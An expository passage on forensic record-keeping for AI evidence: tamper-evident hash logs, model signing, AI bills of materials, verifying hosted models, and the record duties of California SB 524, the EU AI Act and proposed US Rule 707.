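The same kind of log would work for the firearms classifier. Suppose version 2.1 flags a photograph on the seized phone and the laboratory writes six records. Each new hash covers the previous hash and the new record:

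$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is record number $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and the double bar means joining two pieces of data end to end. The starting value $h_0$ could be the hash of the case number. SHA-256, the function that MODEXRE uses, gives values of 64 characters, but the invented ones here have four.

| Record | Contents, shortened | Hash in the original log | Hash recalculated after the edit |
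|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | IMG_2041.jpg, its own hash, its place in the forensic copy | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2. Preparation | Turned upright, shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, hash of the result | 90c7 | 90c7 |
| 3. Model | Firearm classifier 2.1, hashes of weights, code and configuration | b52e | b52e |
| 4. Threshold | 0.90 | 6d08 | c93b |
| 5. Output | Score 0.93, flagged | e1f4 | 05d2 |
| 6. Examiner's decision | Opened the picture at 14:20; a pistol, possibly a replica; name of examiner | 27ab | f86e |

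Months later, someone changes the threshold in record 4 from 0.90 to 0.80. The finding looks the same, because the photograph scored 0.93 and the classifier would have flagged it at either threshold. The person could still have a motive. The error rates on the invented model card apply only at 0.80, so the edit would make them appear to cover this run.

An outside examiner who recalculates the log from the beginning gets the values in the last column. The first three match because they do not depend on the threshold. The last three do not match, although nobody changed the output or the examiner's decision. If the editor replaces the stored hash of record 4 with c93b, the hash of record 5 no longer matches because it covers the old value, so she has to replace every hash from the edit to the end of the log.

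Such a log takes up very little space. At 1,000 characters a record, six records for each of 40,000 pictures come to 240 megabytes, and the laboratory could cut most of that by recording shared settings once.

### Rebuilding the log and preventing it

Someone who controls the whole log can change the threshold, recalculate the hashes of records 4 to 6 in well under a second, and delete the old ones. The new log is consistent, so nobody who has only that log can detect the change. If the examiner made the edit, her digital signature doesn't expose the change, because she can sign the new version too.

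The laboratory can prevent this by sending the last hash, 27ab, to someone outside the laboratory as soon as the examiner finishes. This could be the defence or a timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs both. The editor can later produce a log that ends in f86e, but she can't get an honest service to sign f86e with last spring's date. Since the last hash depends on every earlier record, one timestamp protects all six.

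A public log does the same job without relying on one service's honesty. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, maintains one called Rekor. Software combines the hashes of all entries in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one value remains. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of a billion entries, the operator needs to supply only about 30 hashes, because $2^{30}$ is slightly more than a billion. Outside monitors watch for suspicious entries, and witnesses sign the final value so that the operator cannot show different versions of the log to different people. In the mailing-list discussion *Best practices for signature verifcation*, Josefsson (2026) does not consider relying on a central log a major problem for this reason.

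Entries in a public log may reveal who signed something and when, which could be a problem in a secret investigation. A timestamping service or a private log with outside witnesses avoids this. Researchers have also suggested blockchains, which spread copies of a log over many computers. *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* (Edwards, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) discusses using one as an audit trail for AI models. According to reviews cited by Vela and Pellicer, many proposals to use blockchains for chain of custody never got beyond a laboratory prototype. A laboratory that needs only one trustworthy outside copy of a hash has little reason to build a blockchain.

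An outside timestamp shows that the log existed in its current form at the stamped time, but not that its records are true or complete. An examiner could run the classifier at five thresholds, keep the run she likes and timestamp only that one. To make this harder, the software can register each run with the outside service before the run produces any output, so that the four abandoned runs leave entries too.

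### Signed models and build statements

Record 3 identifies the weights by their hash, but the laboratory also needs to know that the file came from the developer. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a format for signing models. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, the developer's software hashes every file in the model, including the weights and configuration, and signs the list of hashes. The signature is a separate file, so adding it does not change the model. The laboratory then recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list and checks who signed it.

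Checking who signed a model is essential, because someone who uploads a malicious copy can give it a valid signature of their own. In OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), project leader Mihai Maruseac mentions several accounts that offer Llama models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. One belongs to Meta, which develops Llama. Others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to show that a familiar name is no guarantee.

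Developers can sign with a long-term key, but someone may steal it, so the project recommends signing through Sigstore instead. The developer logs in with a company identity and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signature and certificate then go into a public log. If a rogue employee signs an unauthorised model in the company's name, the company can find the entry.

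A signature on the finished model doesn't show how the developer made it. Maruseac recalls interns who sabotaged other interns' work by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved intermediate state from which training later resumed. Signing the resulting model would not have revealed the sabotage.

Signed statements about each build step can expose such problems. In the in-toto format, a statement identifies a file by its hash and makes a claim about it, and whoever vouches for the claim signs it. The developer ralphbean points out in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that a model signature, an account of how someone built the model and a list of its ingredients can all take this form. For version 2 of MODEXRE's model, a build statement could have identified the training data by hash and named the column of labels that the software used. A reader could then have noticed that the software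 used the labels for normal and abnormal traffic, although another column listed the attack types.

The model-signing software had its first full release in April 2025. Its package page, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still labelled the October 2025 version "Alpha", meaning early software. The chip-maker NVIDIA has nevertheless signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The model-sharing site Kaggle has built signing into its upload tool. Maruseac would like programs such as PyTorch, which developers use to run models, to reject any model whose signature fails, but in July 2026 he described this only as a possibility.

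Signed in-toto statements are more common for ordinary software than for models. Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central, three large distribution services, adopted them between May 2024 and January 2025, according to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*. A model's signature file can so far contain only one kind of claim, so a model with a long history may come with dozens of files. OpenSSF plans to put all the claims in one file in version 2. An early proposal gave each signed claim its own line, but somebody could then delete an unwelcome line without invalidating the others. Linking the lines by hash, as in the photograph's log, would expose a deletion from the middle, and a copy of the last hash kept elsewhere would expose a deletion from the end.

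### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program, which companies use mainly to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance on the minimum contents of an AI version. These contents include each model's name, version, producer and hash, how the developer trained it, and the hash and origin of each dataset. Under the guidance, someone who compiles a list without access to the model file should enter its hash as "unknown".

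A bill of materials that includes a hash of the weights would fill a gap in the W3C model card, which has no field for one. But its performance section covers security, uptime, response time and similar measures. The minimum contents do not include error rates, so a classifier could have a complete bill of materials even if nobody had tested it on dim photographs.

In practice, many entries in AI bills of materials are missing. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, generated bills for 97,940 public models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Every bill had the basic fields that identify the document and model, but the part based on model cards was on average less than 20 per cent complete, and only 39 per cent of the bills named a dataset.

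The developers are only partly at fault. Two of the five fields about purpose and background were blank in every bill, and a third field was blank in nearly every one, probably because the software that generated the bills had nowhere to find that information. The score also counts an entry whether or not it is true. The models came from a public website, and vendors of forensic software may do better or worse.

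The *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad, treats a signature as assurance that a component list is the one its author created, but not that the list is accurate or complete. CISA also asks authors to state whether a missing item is unknown to them or being withheld. That distinction would help a defence lawyer seeking a training-data hash, because a court can order the vendor to hand it over only if the vendor has computed it.

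### When the investigator sees only a version name

All these checks are much harder with a hosted model. CISA notes that online services change so often that a new bill of materials for every change could overwhelm both the provider and the customer. The investigator usually receives an answer and a model name. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists changes a provider could make under the same model name to save money, including using a smaller model, storing weights with less precision, shortening the input limit and reusing a stored answer to a similar earlier question. A shorter input limit could be serious when examining a phone, because the model might never receive the second half of a long chat.

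Some evidence suggests that customers do not always get the model they expect. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study of 31 commercial services offering Llama models, in which the outputs of 11 did not fit the published weights. A provider may compress a model to run it faster, so the mismatch does not prove fraud. But a defence expert who downloaded the published weights could fail to reproduce a finding from one of those 11 services and wrongly conclude that the finding was unstable.

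In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example of the faulty financial assistant, the outside regulator can save only transcripts and reported version names, and later learns that the provider has already updated the model. To prevent this, they call for model version attestation, which they define to cover the model version and its settings, the state of any document store the model searched, and the conditions in which the service ran. For a question about a phone, the attestation would have to identify the search index the tool took its passages from.

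Some of this evidence lasts for years and some for less than a second. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order in which to collect it, starting with what disappears first:

| Evidence | How it disappears | Who can usually save it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory of the processors running the model | Overwritten during or between requests | Almost nobody, without tools installed beforehand |
| 2. The full text given to the model, with hidden instructions and retrieved passages | Lost after the request unless software logs it | Whoever runs the tool that assembles it |
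| 3. Network traffic and calls to other tools | Gone once sent | Anyone recording the traffic at the time |
| 4. Working memory of the host computer | Lost when the program or computer restarts | The operator |
| 5. Service logs | Deleted later, or never created | The operator |
| 6. The searchable document store | Changes as people add or remove documents | Whoever maintains the store |
| 7. Saved actions and memory of an AI agent | Missing if the software does not record them | The operator |
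| 8. Weights and checkpoints | Replaced by an update | The provider |
| 9. Training data and its history | Fairly stable | The original developer |

The evidence that lasts longest is often the most useful for finding a cause, but the provider usually holds it. Investigators can reach the evidence near the top more easily, but only if someone was already recording it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not yet tested their approach on a large set of real investigations, and they wrote for people who arrive after something has gone wrong. A laboratory that uses a model as a tool is better placed because it can turn on logging before it first queries the model.

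*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave, points out that usage and billing records may be the only evidence when investigators cannot access the model. Such records could show that a laboratory paid for five runs when its custody log contains only one, although they cannot show whether an answer was right.

### Testing a hosted model from outside

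A laboratory can collect some evidence of a model's identity without the provider's help. *One Token Is Enough* uses prompts such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100. Models give some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. If one model answers 42 in 30 per cent of runs and another in 12 per cent, 200 runs of each would produce about 60 such answers from the first and 24 from the second, a gap far too large to be chance. Each run uses a few dozen input tokens and one output token.

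Closed models have no published weights to compare with, so the laboratory would have to run this test on the day of the analysis and save the results. If a defence expert repeats it a year later and gets a very different pattern, she knows that the service has changed. A similar pattern is weaker evidence that the service is unchanged, because the provider might have sent only some requests to a cheaper model.

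Other methods need the provider's cooperation. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes hiding a mark in the short reasoning summary that some services show beside an answer. An auditor with the right key can check the mark, which has almost no effect on the answer.

Cryptographic proofs could provide stronger evidence. Under *FlashProve-Next*, a provider would supply a proof with each answer, and anyone could use it to check on an ordinary computer that the named model gives that answer to that request. The provider would not have to reveal the model's weights or even its size. The proof would not show which machine did the computation, but an investigator rarely needs to know that.

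Proofs take extra computation, which *IMMACULATE* (2026) limits by having the provider prove only a small random sample of requests. By the calculation used earlier for 60 matching runs, 60 checks give an auditor a 95 per cent chance of catching a provider that cheats on 5 per cent of requests, but only a 45 per cent chance if it cheats on 1 per cent. This is a sensible way to check a service with millions of customers. In a criminal case, however, the court needs to know about one particular answer, which a random sample will almost certainly not include, so the laboratory would have to ask for a proof of that request.

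### Escrow, signatures or proofs

A provider can make an answer checkable in three main ways, which differ in cost and in what an outside expert can do afterwards.

| Method | What a defence expert can do | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow: an independent body keeps a copy of each model version | Run new tests under a court's supervision | Storage, hardware and the risk of theft | The stored model may not be the one that ran |
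| Provider's signature on the request, answer, time and hash of the weights | Hold the provider to its statement | Very little | The statement may be false |
| Cryptographic proof for the request | Check that the named model gives this answer | Extra computation and new software | She cannot test the model on other evidence |

An image classifier is cheap to hold in escrow because it may fit on a memory stick. A language model with 235 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 470 gigabytes. Twelve versions a year come to about 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Running the model is more expensive than storing it, because an expert would need at least six graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. Providers will also worry that a stolen copy could destroy their business, so they would probably insist that the expert work on the escrow body's computers.

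A signature and escrow work better together. The provider signs the hash of its weights with each answer and deposits those weights in escrow. If a dispute arises, an expert checks that the deposited file's hash matches the signed one, then reruns the original prompt on the deposited model. A provider that secretly used a cheaper model could still have signed the hash of the better one, but a clearly different result on the rerun could expose the substitution.

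For a classifier that sorts photographs, the laboratory should insist on its own copy of the signed weights, since keeping one takes little effort. For a large hosted model, the most practical arrangement is a signed answer with the weights held in escrow, because the defence can then test how often the model errs. A proof is worth the extra effort when the provider refuses to deposit its weights and the case depends on what its model answered.

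## Record-keeping duties in California and the European Union

A laboratory can freeze its models and keep a log that exposes tampering, but in most places no law requires either. Two laws require some of these records. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, covers police reports that software drafts from recordings or dictation. The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of police systems, but its record-keeping duties for them begin only in December 2027.

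### How Draft One writes a report

Axon, which makes body cameras for police, also sells Draft One, a program that writes the first draft of an officer's report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, collected manuals, emails, software settings and finished reports from agencies that use the program, and published its findings in July 2025. Draft One sends the spoken words from a body-camera recording to a variant of ChatGPT, which turns them into a narrative. It does not process the video, so the draft will not include a knife that nobody mentioned. The officer fills in the bracketed gaps that the program leaves, corrects the text, signs an acknowledgement and copies the result into the report. Draft One does not keep the draft after the officer closes the window.

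Suppose a suspect says "I didn't go in", but the officer's signed report states that he admitted going in. A defence lawyer with the recording can prove that the report is wrong, but she can't tell whether the software misheard him or the officer changed a correct draft. The difference matters at trial because overlooking the software's mistake would be careless, while inventing an admission would be dishonest. Running Draft One again would not settle the question, since the new draft could differ from the first.

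Axon chose not to keep the drafts. In a recorded discussion that EFF quotes, one of its product managers said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon manager compared the program to a word processor, because nobody expects an officer to save every version of a typed report. In a statement to Ars Technica for *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon said that police have long saved only the final, approved report and that a human officer remains responsible for it.

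The comparison with a word processor is weak because an officer who typed an earlier version can answer questions about it in court, but nobody can cross-examine the program that wrote the first version of a Draft One report. Axon is right that the officer is responsible for the signed text, but knowing who is responsible does not explain how a mistake got into it.

Axon's software logs that an officer requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings, but it does not log what the draft contained. Some agencies could not find the reports written with Draft One, including police in Lafayette, Indiana, who told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from December 2024 to March 2025 because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for that wording.

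EFF opposes AI-written police reports, but Axon's product manager confirmed EFF's main finding, that the company does not store the drafts that Draft One produces. EFF's conclusion that there is "no meaningful way to audit" Draft One goes a little too far, since anyone with the recording can check a report against it.

### What SB 524 requires

The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers. It is now section 13663 of the California Penal Code. It applies to software that drafts a report's narrative from body-camera or dashboard-camera recordings, or from an officer's dictation. For these reports:

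- the text must name every AI program used and state that AI wrote the report fully or in part;
- the officer must sign to verify having reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct;
- the agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report;
- for the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any recordings used.

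The first draft is the most valuable of these records because it shows whether the software introduced a false admission that the officer missed, or the officer added it later. A lawyer could also compare several hundred drafts with the final reports to see whether an officer ever corrects anything. Drafts can help prosecutors too, because a dozen corrections are good evidence that the officer read the draft.

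The statute, however, defines the first draft as the "initial" text that AI produces, so if an officer generated three drafts and edited the third, the agency would have to keep only the first. Anyone who compared that draft with the report would then attribute the software's later changes to the officer. An agency can avoid this by keeping every draft.

The audit trail, which lawmakers narrowed before they passed the bill, need not include the model version, the prompt, the transcript or the time of use. An outside examiner therefore could not reproduce the draft. This is tolerable while the recording exists, because the recording is better evidence of what people said than any rerun of the software. But section 13663 only requires the agency to identify the recording, and other rules determine how long the agency keeps it.

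A vendor may not share, sell or otherwise use the information it processes, except for the agency's purposes or under a court order. It may still access the data to fix faults, reduce bias, improve accuracy or refine the system. Refining the system could change the model used for later reports, and the agency would not have to record the change.

EFF argued in July 2025 that any police use of Draft One would be unlawful under the bill, because the program did not retain drafts. That is not quite right, because the duty falls on the agency, which could save an untouched copy before the officer starts editing. But this would fail whenever an officer forgot, so automatic storage is much safer. The bill's author said that labels, audit trails and saved recordings were "already features built into products", according to the California Legislature, but did not include saved first drafts in that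 list.

Section 13663 contains no penalty and does not exclude a report from court if its draft is missing. Agencies also do not have to publish how many reports they draft with AI or how many drafts they keep. Failures to keep drafts are therefore most likely to be discovered when a defence lawyer asks for a draft and the agency cannot produce it.

Utah passed a lighter law in 2025, SB 180, which requires a disclaimer and an officer's certification but not a saved draft. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, went further than either state by refusing to accept any police narrative written with AI.

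SB 524 does not cover AI that analyses other evidence. If a language model summarises the contents of a seized phone, or a classifier searches them for images of firearms, section 13663 does not require any record of the analysis.

### Which police systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act covers some analysis of evidence. It places most of its record-keeping duties on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. These include remote biometric identification, such as a face search, and profiling people during a criminal investigation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that reproduces the Act, they also include police use of AI to evaluate the reliability of evidence.

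Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose intended by its provider, usually the company that sells it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that a human check on the output does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. Treating a face search as only a lead, as the trial judge did in Arteaga's case, would therefore not free a provider or a police force from the Act's duties.

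A provider can claim an exemption for a system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people. The provider makes this assessment itself and must document it. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives draft examples of police systems on both sides of the line:

| System | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Checking whether a photo, video or recording has been altered | High-risk |
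| Assessing the authenticity of data from a phone | High-risk |
| Assessing the credibility of a witness or informant | High-risk |
| Picking out possible suspects from witness descriptions and personal data | High-risk |
| Enhancing images or recovering data from devices | Not high-risk |
| Detecting weapons and other objects | Not high-risk |
| Matching marks on a bullet to a database | Not high-risk |
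| Tagging financial documents before someone assesses their reliability | Exempt as a narrow or preparatory task |

The guidelines could still change. The law firm Skadden's summary, *AI Act Update* (2026), notes that the Commission published them on 19 May and that they are not strictly binding, though regulators will probably follow them. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

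The Service Desk's reasoning that image enhancement only helps a human expert, who then examines the result, is hard to reconcile with *State v. Puloka*, where the software had altered what an expert would be examining. A logging duty might have preserved the settings that were missing in that case. The Commission has limited room to include such software, because Annex III refers to evaluating the reliability of evidence, which an enhancement model doesn't do.

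The firearms classifier also seems to fall outside the high-risk rules, so the Act would not require a log of its use, even if it missed many firearms. The Act would require a log for a program that checked whether one of the flagged photographs was genuine.

A low-risk component can come under the rules because of what it is connected to. Under the draft guidelines, AI systems that together influence a decision about a person count as one system. An enhancement model would therefore be covered if it were built into a face search program, but not if it were sold separately.

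Language models that analyse phone data are harder to classify. A model that only summarises chats is probably outside the high-risk list, but one that infers a suspect's habits and relationships may be profiling, which would make it high-risk. Cybercheck's "cyber profiles" may be high-risk for the same reason.

A police force that uses a general chatbot for a high-risk task its maker never intended can become the provider under Article 25 of the Act and take on the provider's duties, including writing the technical documentation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original maker to help with documentation and technical access, unless the maker has clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A force that ignores such a restriction could have to document the model without having seen its training data.

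### From technical documentation to logs

Article 11 requires a provider to prepare technical documentation before it sells a system. The documentation must describe the system's versions, the origin and labelling of its training data, and how the provider tested it, with dated and signed test reports. This is much more than the optional fields of the W3C model card cover. The 2026 amendments let more companies, including "small mid-caps" (those with fewer than 750 employees), use a simplified form. This could affect forensic software in particular, because many of its makers are small.

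Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically. Afroze describes these logs as identifying the period of operation and the relevant input data for high-risk systems in general. The Act specifies such details only for remote biometric identification. For a face search, the log must include at least:

- when each use began and ended;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
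- the people who verified the result.

For other high-risk systems, the Act states only the purposes of the logs, such as detecting risks and monitoring the system in use. A program that checks whether a video is genuine could comply without recording the threshold it applied to a particular file.

Even the Act's minimum list for face searches omits much of what Arteaga's lawyers requested, including the other candidates, their scores and the edits to the probe image. It also doesn't require the system to keep an image that produced no match, even though a failed search, like New Jersey's own in Arteaga's case, can help the defence.

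Under Article 13, the provider must give its customers instructions for use. These must state the system's accuracy, the conditions that can affect it and, where appropriate, how the system performs on particular groups of people. They must also explain how to collect and read the logs. The police need the instructions to operate the system, so a defence lawyer could ask the police for them instead of the provider.

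The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market or into service. The police force, as an organisation using the system, is a "deployer" under the Act and must keep logs for at least six months, according to the summary in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. The full wording, reproduced by Blue Note Logic, limits this duty to logs under the deployer's control. If the vendor runs the system and holds the logs, Article 19 gives the vendor the same six-month minimum.

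For searches of recorded footage, the police must also document each use in the relevant police file, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* shows. They must make that record available on request to the market surveillance authority (the regulator that enforces the Act) and the data protection authority, but may withhold sensitive operational data.

### When the duties begin

The duties for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. It left the articles on logs, instructions and retention unchanged.

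Many systems will have longer to comply. If a provider put a system on the market before December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption covers the whole "type and model", so a vendor that sold one copy before December 2027 can later sell the same design to other police forces and not have to comply until 2030.

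Vendors have a reason to leave old designs unchanged, because a significant design change would bring an older system under the new duties. An unchanged model is easier for an outside examiner to test, but a vendor might also delay a useful correction to avoid those duties. The regulation does not specify whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant design change.

### One robbery under both laws

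To compare the laws, suppose the same events happen in California and in an EU country on 1 March 2028. A man robs a shop, and police run a still from the security footage through a face search program that first went on the market in January 2028. A detective chooses the third of the ten candidates it returns. Another officer records an interview with the shop assistant on a body camera, and software drafts the report, which mentions the face search.

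| Record | Law that requires it | Minimum period | Who can see it under that law |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI draft of the report | SB 524 | As long as the report | No outside access specified |
| Name of the officer who used the drafting software, and the recording used | SB 524 | As long as the report | No outside access specified |
| Log of the face search | AI Act | Six months, to 1 September 2028 | Regulators, on request |
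| Entry about the search in the police file | AI Act | Not specified in the Act | Regulators, except for sensitive operational data |
| Technical documentation of the face search system | AI Act | Ten years, to January 2038 | Regulators |
| Full candidate list with scores | Neither | None | Nobody |

The two laws hardly overlap. In California, a defence lawyer could find out which words in the report came from a machine, but SB 524 would not help her learn how the police found her client. In the EU country, a regulator could inspect the search, but the Act's high-risk rules probably would not require anyone to save the draft report. If police later used a classifier to find a photograph of a gun on the man's phone, neither law would require a record of that processing.

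### A duty to keep a log and a right to see it

The defendant does not appear in the table's last column. In California, the defence has to obtain the draft through discovery. Prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the defendant and relevant statements by witnesses they intend to call. An officer's earlier version of events would normally be such a statement, but under section 13663 a draft is not an officer's statement. This is fair to an officer who did not write the draft, but it also removes the most obvious argument for disclosing it automatically. A defence lawyer can still argue that a draft containing a serious error favours the defendant, although she may have to persuade a judge before seeing the draft.

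European defendants also have to rely on law outside the AI Act. Directive 2012/13/EU entitles them, with some exceptions, to access the material evidence the authorities hold, whether for or against them. The entry in the police file has a good chance of reaching the defence this way. A server log is less likely to, because a court might regard it as a technical record rather than evidence in the case.

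Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision with legal effects on a high-risk system's output. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It might reveal that a face search led to an arrest, but a police force could provide it without handing over the log. National law may also restrict the right.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documents created under the Act, but since the 2026 amendments they must request them through the market surveillance authority. They can use these documents to investigate how a system performs across many cases, which a single defendant cannot do. But they do not represent the defendant, and their investigations may finish long after the trial.

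The documentation duties in the EU's AI Act mainly serve regulators. However, lawmakers warned in the preamble that the right of defence could suffer if police systems are "not sufficiently transparent, explainable and documented", as quoted in Timelex's *Understanding the impact of the AI act for Law Enforcement*.

Afroze proposes that courts adopt the duties as standards for evidence. A court would presume that output is inadmissible if the technical documentation is missing, and would treat missing logs as a break in the chain of custody. This would give police a strong reason to keep records. However, the retention period would have to change first, because a force that lawfully deleted a log after six months would be penalised for following the Act.

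### Six months is shorter than most criminal cases

If the police in Arteaga's case had searched for the robber in December 2019, a log kept for six months would have expired in June 2020, almost two years before the trial judge ruled on his request for records and three years before the appeals court reversed her ruling. Tybear Miles's dispute over similar records reached New Jersey's highest court five years after the shooting. Both appeals were about records, and an appeal against a conviction would have come even later.

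Software faults can take even longer to emerge, and a log kept for six months would be useless in a review of past convictions like the one at the UK's Serious Fraud Office.

Six months is only the minimum. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs "for a period appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. If that purpose is to identify suspects, a police force can reasonably conclude that it should keep the logs for as long as the case lasts, including appeals. Storage is no obstacle, since ten thousand searches a year, at one megabyte each with the probe image, take up 10 gigabytes.

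Privacy is a better reason for caution, because the logs contain faces and names, and data protection law may require the police to delete them. A police force could address both concerns by deleting logs of searches that played no part in any case and keeping the rest with the relevant case files.

The ten-year period for keeping technical documentation can also end too early, because it starts when the system goes on the market, not when police use it. If police used the January 2028 system in a case in 2037, the provider could discard the documentation the following year, possibly before the trial.

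California avoids this problem for drafts by requiring agencies to keep them as long as the report, a period set by other rules. Cities can generally destroy records after two years if the council and the city attorney agree, though agencies tend to keep reports on serious crimes much longer. Some people serving 15 years or more for a serious or violent felony can ask a court for material they should have received at trial, and the draft would still exist if the agency had kept the report.

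In the European example, the defence could lose the log before it had a chance to ask for it. If the police identify the man on 1 March but do not arrest him until October, the six months will already have passed. His lawyer may learn from the police file that a search took place, but she can no longer use the log to check which database the police searched or which image produced the match.

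## Proposed US Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence

In August 2025 the US federal judiciary published a draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which has not become law. It would require a party offering machine output without an expert to show that the output is reliable, as federal courts already require for expert testimony. Such a requirement can give investigators a reason to keep a log even where no statute requires one, because a court can exclude a model's output if they can't show that it is reliable.

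### An expert's method and a machine's output

The requirement goes back to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told judges to examine the method behind scientific testimony before a jury hears it. The Court suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use and whether the field generally accepts it. The court in *State v. Puloka* applied the older *Frye* test, under which general acceptance is decisive.

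Federal Rule 702 now sets four requirements. The party offering an expert must persuade the judge that, more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony has enough facts or data behind it;
- the expert's principles and methods are reliable;
- the expert applied them reliably to this case.

Rule 702 is about witnesses, so it does not clearly apply when a machine produces the conclusion and no expert testifies. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, and his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) gives the example of a face recognition result presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. Under Rule 902(13), a party may not need even that witness, because a written certificate can establish that an electronic process produced the record.

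Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, gave the committee the example of a seized phone. In her view, a plain copy of the phone's data may need no expert, but using an AI tool to search the copy for patterns or infer relationships between people is expert work. She thought a court should therefore test the tool's output as it would test an expert's.

The published draft applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human. It exempted "simple scientific instruments", which would include thermometers.

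The committee has since revised the text to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine output, write out the four requirements and drop the exemption for instruments. The new version ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a judge accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances". The party offering the evidence must also give the other side reasonable notice. Facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as a distance from Google Maps, are exempt.

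### Records for each requirement

Suppose prosecutors offer a printout in which an AI tool names one man as the organiser of a drug network, based on the calls and messages on a seized phone. The officer who ran the tool can't explain how it works. These records would help the prosecution under the revised draft:

| Requirement | Useful records |
|---|---|
| The evidence will help the jury | The question put to the tool, its definition of "organiser", and its intended use from the model card |
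| It has sufficient facts or data behind it | The hash of the forensic copy, a list of the messages processed and left out, and a description of the training data |
| The method is reliable | Validation results with error rates, preferably from an independent tester |
| The tool applied the method reliably | The processing record, with the model version, settings, raw output and later human changes |

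As with the firearms classifier, an error rate is useful only if the test data resemble the evidence in the case. If the suspect wrote in both Arabic and English, the prosecution would need test results from phones with messages in both languages.

The words "more likely than not" describe how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable, not how often the tool must be right. A judge who is certain that a tool is right only 51 per cent of the time could exclude its output for that reason.

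A draft note to accompany the rule suggests that judges examine, among other things, whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether independent evaluators can get access to the system, and whether the other side has received enough information about how it works. It also suggests examining what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A missing log would therefore count against the evidence without automatically excluding it. This is milder than Afroze's proposal to treat missing logs as a break in the chain of custody.

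The note also advises judges to exclude the output of an unexplainable process "in most cases". A party can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by producing validation studies that show a low error rate. This exception will matter a great deal, because nobody can fully explain why a large model's weights produce a particular answer. A good test on similar phones is better evidence of accuracy than a plausible explanation.

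### Why authentication is easier

Rule 901 instead concerns whether an item is what the party offering it claims. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate the output of a process by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". This is a weak test of reliability because the standard of proof is low. Rule 901(a), as quoted in Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025), requires only evidence "sufficient to support a finding".

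The difference could decide the dispute over the drug network. If a detective testifies that the tool gave correct answers in three earlier cases, a reasonable jury might find the tool accurate, and that could be enough to satisfy Rule 901(b)(9). A judge who doubts that three successes prove much would still have to accept that the rule was met. Under Rule 707, the same judge would have to be persuaded, and would probably ask for the validation study.

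The draft note treats evidence that meets Rule 702 or 707 as automatically meeting Rule 901(b)(9), but not the reverse. The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried has called on the committee to eliminate Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines his proposal using federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026. Eliminating the rule would end the overlap for AI, but parties would need another way to authenticate the output of ordinary, non-expert systems.

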